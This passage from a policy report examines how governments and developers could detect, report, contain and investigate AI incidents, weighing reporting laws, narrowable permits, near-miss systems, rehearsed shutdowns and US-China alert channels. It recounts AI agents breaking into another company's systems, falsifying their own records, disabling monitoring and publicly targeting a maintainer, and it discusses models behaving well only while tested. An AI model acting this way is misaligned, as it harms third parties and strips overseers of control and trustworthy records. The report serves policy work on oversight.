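Governments can also decide what they buy. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would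 take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The warning that this could take years is plausible for the economy as a whole, because nobody has a list of the products that contain these models, and a contractor may not know what its software suppliers use. A single firm could often move much faster, especially if it has not retrained the model on its own data. Federal contracts could help find the models, because an agency can require its suppliers to name every model in a product. That would be useful even without a ban, and for American models as well as Chinese ones.

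The chairs' recommendations are not law, and they address a general risk rather than a particular fault. A procurement ban would also not apply to private users, so it could not protect the public from a defective model the way a car recall can.

The inability to recall an open-weight model also benefits people who depend on it, because no company or government can suddenly take it away. In July, Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse the attack. Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that the company tried American models first, but their safety restrictions got in the way, so it had to use GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Banning such models from sensitive infrastructure could leave defenders without a suitable tool during an attack, unless American developers give them a substitute that will do the work.

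## Which incident-handling structures would work for more capable systems?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. A California official concluded that the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. The damage was limited, but more capable systems could do more harm in less time. Some existing arrangements may work only because today's failures are fairly slow and easy to see.

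### Four things that get harder

A 72-hour reporting deadline, like the one New York will introduce in January, gives a company little time to report, but software can do a lot in 72 hours. In a hypothetical case where an agent breaks into accounts and the number affected doubles every six hours, one account becomes 4,096 by the deadline. At that rate, the agent would have broken into every available account long before California's 15-day reporting deadline.

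A system may also hide its faults. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in July, and the company later reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. The falsifications were small, but an investigator who trusted such records could clear a faulty system.

Many services depend on the same few models. A fault in one model can appear as a handful of odd errors in each of several hundred products, and switching off the model would stop all of those products at once.

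The cause may also be hard to find. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update before it knew which change was responsible. With a more complex model, investigators might take months to find the cause, or never find it.

These problems suggest four tests for an incident-handling structure:

- **Speed:** Can someone limit the harm faster than it spreads?
- **Outside evidence:** Does the structure still work if the system's own records are wrong?
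- **Reach:** Does it cover every product that uses the model, including errors that show up only in the totals?
- **Unknown cause:** Can people decide what to do next, and when the system may return, if nobody has explained the failure?

### Planning the correction before the failure

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) did much to shape the idea that AI developers should prepare for such failures in advance. It assumes that tests before release will miss some dangers, and borrows from how companies prepare for cyberattacks. A developer would decide beforehand how to restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The developer would also warn its business customers that it might have to take these steps.

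The plan requires the developer to control access to the model, so it does not work for open-weight models. It also leaves the decision to the developer, which may be reluctant to act against its own product. Later research has therefore focused on getting information to people outside the company.

### Three ways to collect reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, proposes combining three reporting channels. The law would require companies to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, under clear guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate channel. One authority would set minimum requirements for all reports, and agencies in each sector could adapt them.

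Each reporting channel can pick up incidents that the others miss. For example, users may notice problems that lawmakers didn't think of when they decided which events must be reported. A study of aircraft hitting wildlife, which Wei and Heim cite, estimated that American reporting systems captured 91% of the collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

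The public channel already exists in a basic form. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents by September 2023. The AIAAIC Repository had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. Both rely on people sending in media reports. Dixon and Frase found that the two are hard to compare because they define harm differently.

Neither database can make a company hand over its logs. Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, not from the industry or government bodies that know the most about a failure.

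Reports also often fail to reach the manufacturer or the regulator. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If people treat AI products the same way, the app maker will hear about most errors, and the model's developer and the regulator will hear about few. Requiring app makers to pass serious reports to the developer would help.

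### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

In a November 2025 study, Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and for California's law on the most capable AI models.

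| Design choice | ASRS | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mixed, since the state can also fine developers |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
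| Anonymity | NASA removes identities | Confidential reports |
| What happens next | NASA shares the lessons | Yearly summary without company names |

An incident-handling system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system meant for learning usually includes a promise not to punish people who report incidents, but holding companies responsible requires names and penalties, so the study favours separate systems for the two goals.

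The study does not calculate whether reporting is worth its cost, and its cases are all American. Aviation also differs from AI because everyone in it works in one industry. Harm from a general-purpose model could occur in a hospital, a bank or a school, and perhaps nobody there would know which model was involved.

One option is a single AI reporting office like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and sends each to the right agency. The AI office could also record which model each product used. A single contact point could help avoid the fragmentation of American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements that sometimes overlap.

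### Ten incidents, three of them discarded

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting rules would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They wrote eight criteria based on AI laws and on older rules for areas such as disease outbreaks, banking and nuclear accidents. They applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, then changed some of the facts to see when the result would change.

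Five incidents qualified for escalation, meaning they needed international coordination. They were a spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, the sexual images made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, and two Russian influence operations. Two others merited only an alert. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which researchers opened in under three minutes. The other was a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

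The remaining three cases did not meet the criteria. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Military targeting systems were outside the scope. In the third case, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. This case did not qualify because AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not its cause. That is logical, but an incident system has an important gap if it cannot record ignored warnings.

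The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, and less well for many small harms. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 images an hour without the subjects' consent, but each image might score only two or three on a five-point severity scale. The case qualified for escalation only after the researchers treated the images as a group. Even then, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level four in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions, so escalating them seems to have depended partly on judgement.

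Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU AI Act and SB 53:

- **Waiting for harm.** A developer may see that someone has stolen its model's weights but not what the thief does with them. Under international health rules, by contrast, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.
- **Judging each event alone.** The EU's law on digital resilience in finance makes firms combine incidents that share a cause. The AI rules do not.
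- **Thresholds that are hard to use.** A developer cannot easily measure an infringement of fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds for a catastrophe are clear but miss a great deal.
- **Assuming that an incident begins and ends.** Some harm is always happening at a low level, so a rule that looks for events either never reacts or never stops reacting.

For continuing harm, they suggest the approach banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that number rose to 600,000 in the week after an update, the increase could trigger a report even though nobody could attribute any one person's illness to the model.

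This is the best available idea for harm that shows up only in totals, but it needs agreed definitions and continuous data, and developers hold most of that data. The limit could also come to look like an acceptable level of harm, although half a million people at risk would deserve attention even if the number never changed.

The study is small, and the same team wrote the criteria and judged the results. It can show that a type of failure goes undetected, but not how often.

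### Six structures against the four tests

The table gives a rough judgement of six structures, and the reasons follow.

| Structure | Speed | Outside evidence | Reach | Unknown cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits that an authority can narrow at once | Strong | Weak without other sources | Strong only if the permit covers the model | Strong |
| Mandatory reports with deadlines | Weak | Weak if based on the system's logs | Fair if reports name the model | Strong if the first report can be incomplete |
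| Confidential near-miss reports | Weak | Strong | Fair | Strong |
| Separate investigator | Weak | Strong with its own access | Strong | Fair |
| Check on the remedy | Weak | Strong if the system cannot recognise the test | Fair | Strong |
| Rehearsed shutdown with a fallback | Strong | Strong if the controls are out of the system's reach | Strong, except for downloaded copies | Strong |

### Permits that an authority can narrow

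An airliner may fly only while its type has official approval, so regulators can ground it before they understand what went wrong. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The final accident reports came months or years later.

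California used the same kind of power when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars stay on city streets. For a general-purpose model, an authority might forbid unattended agents or requests about computer intrusion and allow all other uses. The measures that O'Brien, Ee and Williams listed would give the developer the technical means to comply.

The United States has no approval process for general-purpose models like the one for aircraft, and requiring approval could delay useful products and favour companies with large legal departments. But an authority could have the power to restrict a model's use without first approving every release. A developer could register a model, launch it the same day and accept that the authority may restrict certain uses in an emergency. A court or senior official should review each restriction within days, because an authority that can act on weak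 evidence will sometimes be wrong.

### Reports with a deadline

Mandatory reporting produces far more information than voluntary reporting. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 harmful events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. The true gap is probably smaller, since the voluntary system covered only the most serious events. Dixon and Frase also report that between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After it made reporting mandatory, it recorded 522 crashes in under two years. These figures are not directly comparable either, because an investigation takes much more work than a report, and the number of cars with such systems was growing.

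Reporting can also change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key.

Companies can exploit vague reporting rules, and if the rules are broad, they can overwhelm officials with trivial reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes starting with mandatory reports for a few narrowly defined, severe events and leaving other reports voluntary. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but it could repeat the weakness that Gomez and colleagues found if "severe" means that people have already been hurt.

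A short list of reportable incidents could still include early warnings, such as stolen weights, a model that evades its developer's controls, or an agent that enters someone else's computers, even if no one is injured. The first report should take minutes to write and go out within hours, with the explanation to follow. Whoever receives the report also needs the power to act on it.

### Telling someone about a near miss

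A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can report it to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the pilot's identity from the report, and the aviation regulator normally cannot use the report to punish anyone. ASRS has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, and Wei and Heim note that it has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

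Near misses are useful mainly because they are common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm, so a hospital that waited for major harm would have very few chances to learn.

This model has not always worked outside aviation. NASA runs a similar programme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it did not work. AI companies may behave more like railways than airlines. They compete fiercely and share little about their models. Unions helped negotiate protections for some aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

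The law could get around this by protecting individual employees who report, whether or not their company wants to take part. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so an engineer there might have had something to report. The protection should not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and reports should go to a body that cannot fine the company. An engineer's account would also be independent of the system's logs, but only if the engineer had noticed something missing from them.

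### An investigator with nothing to defend

A regulator that approved a product may not want to discover that the approval was a mistake. Wei and Heim report that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports for a similar reason. The NTSB has no such approvals to defend. It also lets the companies involved take part in its investigations, which probably makes them more willing to cooperate. Its inquiry into Waymo found a remote worker's error that the company's recall had not covered.

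Dixon and Frase suggest collecting incident data automatically to support the AI investigation agency that CSET wants. Aircraft recorders, for example, store data in a protected unit so that it survives even if the aircraft is destroyed. The equivalent for AI agents would be a log that is kept on separate computers and that the agents cannot edit or switch off.

Few people have the skills for this work, and the developers already employ many of them. Investigators would also need access to models and training data that companies guard closely. Even a small inquiry can be useful, though. METR's short inquiry at OpenAI found a motive that earlier accounts had missed, even though METR could examine only what OpenAI allowed. A legal right of access would remove that limit, and confidentiality rules could protect trade secrets while letting investigators publish their conclusions.

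An investigation is too slow to contain an incident, and it might never identify a single cause. Investigators could still report which explanations they had ruled out, which would help whoever decides whether to return the system to service.

### Checking that the repair worked

After the first 737 MAX crash, the US regulator ordered new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash showed that the instructions were not enough. US authorities then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, ran their own test flights and required new software and training. Europe's regulator did a separate review and lifted its grounding about two months later. NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus fix is a similar check, except that the cars stayed on the road during it.

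Checking that a rare fault has been repaired takes many test runs. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, an unrepaired system would have about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent runs without a failure. For a fault that appears once in a million uses, it takes about three million runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Testers don't need to know the cause of the fault to use this method, since they only have to count failures.

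Counting test runs without a failure assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A capable model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over, in which case even three million clean runs would prove little. Testers would need to draw cases from real use and vary them, and the authority should keep some of them secret from the developer.

Companies can fairly object that every extra month of checking keeps a useful product from the people who need it. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their return also leads to more injuries. Returning a system in stages reduces the harm from delay. A model could first go back to users who can easily check its answers, and the rollout would stop automatically if the error rate passed a set limit.

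### Practising the shutdown

American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with local authorities every two years, and federal officials evaluate it. The exercises tend to reveal ordinary problems, such as a wrong telephone number, that are much better found before a real emergency.

A shutdown plan also has to cover what happens after the system stops. At Fukushima, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in March 2011. They were still hot and needed cooling, but the tsunami knocked out the backup power for it, and three reactors melted down. The robotaxis in Wuhan had a milder version of the same problem when they stopped as designed and left their passengers in the fast lane.

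In an AI incident exercise, the developer would first show that it can stop every running agent within a set number of minutes, using controls the agents cannot reach. The organisations that depend on the model would then work without it for a few hours. A hospital might find that doctors can still write their own notes but that staff no longer know how to schedule the operating theatres.

Gomez and colleagues describe a Bank of England rule that makes financial firms decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. A hospital could set a similar limit, such as four hours without scheduling, and then check whether its fallback is working within that time.

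A rule requiring a fallback should exempt services that people can easily do without, because organisations would be right to object that a fallback is expensive and that they bought the model to save money. For hospitals, emergency lines and power grids, a shutdown may be unthinkable without a fallback, and an authority's power to order a shutdown would then be of little use. The fallback could be staff, older software or a different model, even a downloaded one, as it was for Hugging Face in July. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, but they may keep a service running when another model is shut down.

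If a government could adopt only two of the six structures, it should probably choose rehearsed shutdowns and permits that it can narrow, because the others are too slow to limit harm that spreads within hours. But it would need a way to learn when to use them, which is a strong argument for adding early-warning reports.

### Alerts across borders

In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. No equivalent treaty exists for AI, although a hosted model that malfunctions can cause harm in dozens of countries the same day.

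In late September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a channel to alert each other to AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is partly meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

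A week later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also said that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An American company might learn of a leak like that before anyone in China did, so both sides could gain from a working channel.

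By 10 November, Bessent had said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, and no public account since appears to describe the channel in use.

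A short undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes one version of the missing rules. Each government would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. They would describe the model, the failure, its effects and whether it had been contained.

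The $200,000 threshold is far too low. A single case of fraud could exceed it, and officials who receive alerts every day will stop reading them. Forty-eight hours is also slow for reporting an attack that may look deliberate. A better rule would require a one-line message within an hour or two for a very short list of events, such as an agent operating on the other country's networks outside its developer's control. Regular test messages would also help. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the general point in its title.

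A government also can only pass on warnings it receives. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. As of November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since passed laws, but the US federal government, which would have to send the alert to Beijing, still has no general reporting requirement for such AI.

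The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, also promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories could make the call more useful by naming a contact at each company who can be reached at night.

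The OECD's work is more modest and partly in operation. Since 2023 its monitor has collected and classified news reports of AI incidents. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that analysts can compare records from different countries. The framework is voluntary. A common form won't provide warnings in time, but it could help analysts see when incidents in Spain, Japan and Canada involve the same model.

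Cross-border handling has a firmer legal basis inside the EU, because a national ban under the AI Act can extend to all 27 countries. No public case has used this procedure so far.

### What China, the EU and the US have shown

The table uses the clearest documented case from any sector in each place. "Shown in practice" means an authority or a legal duty played a part at least once, even if the step did not work well. "Absent" means the cases described so far contain no public example.

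Most of the examples concern cars, medical devices or apps. For general-purpose models, much more exists only in law or not at all.

| Step | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: an authority looks for faults | Shown in practice: CAC inspections of AI products | Shown in practice: Italy's technical checks on Replika | Shown in practice: NHTSA's use of media reports to find Waymo's school-bus fault |
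| Reporting: companies report failures | Only in law: no published reports from AI providers | Shown in practice for medical devices; only in law under the AI Act | Shown in practice: Waymo's report on the Santa Monica crash |
| Containment: an authority halts or narrows use | Shown in practice: removal of AI products | Shown in practice: Italy's block on ChatGPT | Shown in practice: California's freeway restriction |
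| Investigation: an independent body publishes findings | Absent: no published findings on Wuhan | Shown in practice: Dutch findings on the benefits model | Shown in practice: the NTSB's preliminary findings on Waymo |
| Correction: a public record describes the remedy | Shown in practice: Xiaomi's recall | Shown in practice: DeepSeek's commitments on false answers | Shown in practice: Waymo's and Tesla's recalls |
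| Return to service: the company first meets an authority's stated conditions | Absent: no published conditions for Wuhan | Shown in practice: ChatGPT's return to Italy, though without a published test | Only in law: Waymo has yet to meet California's conditions |
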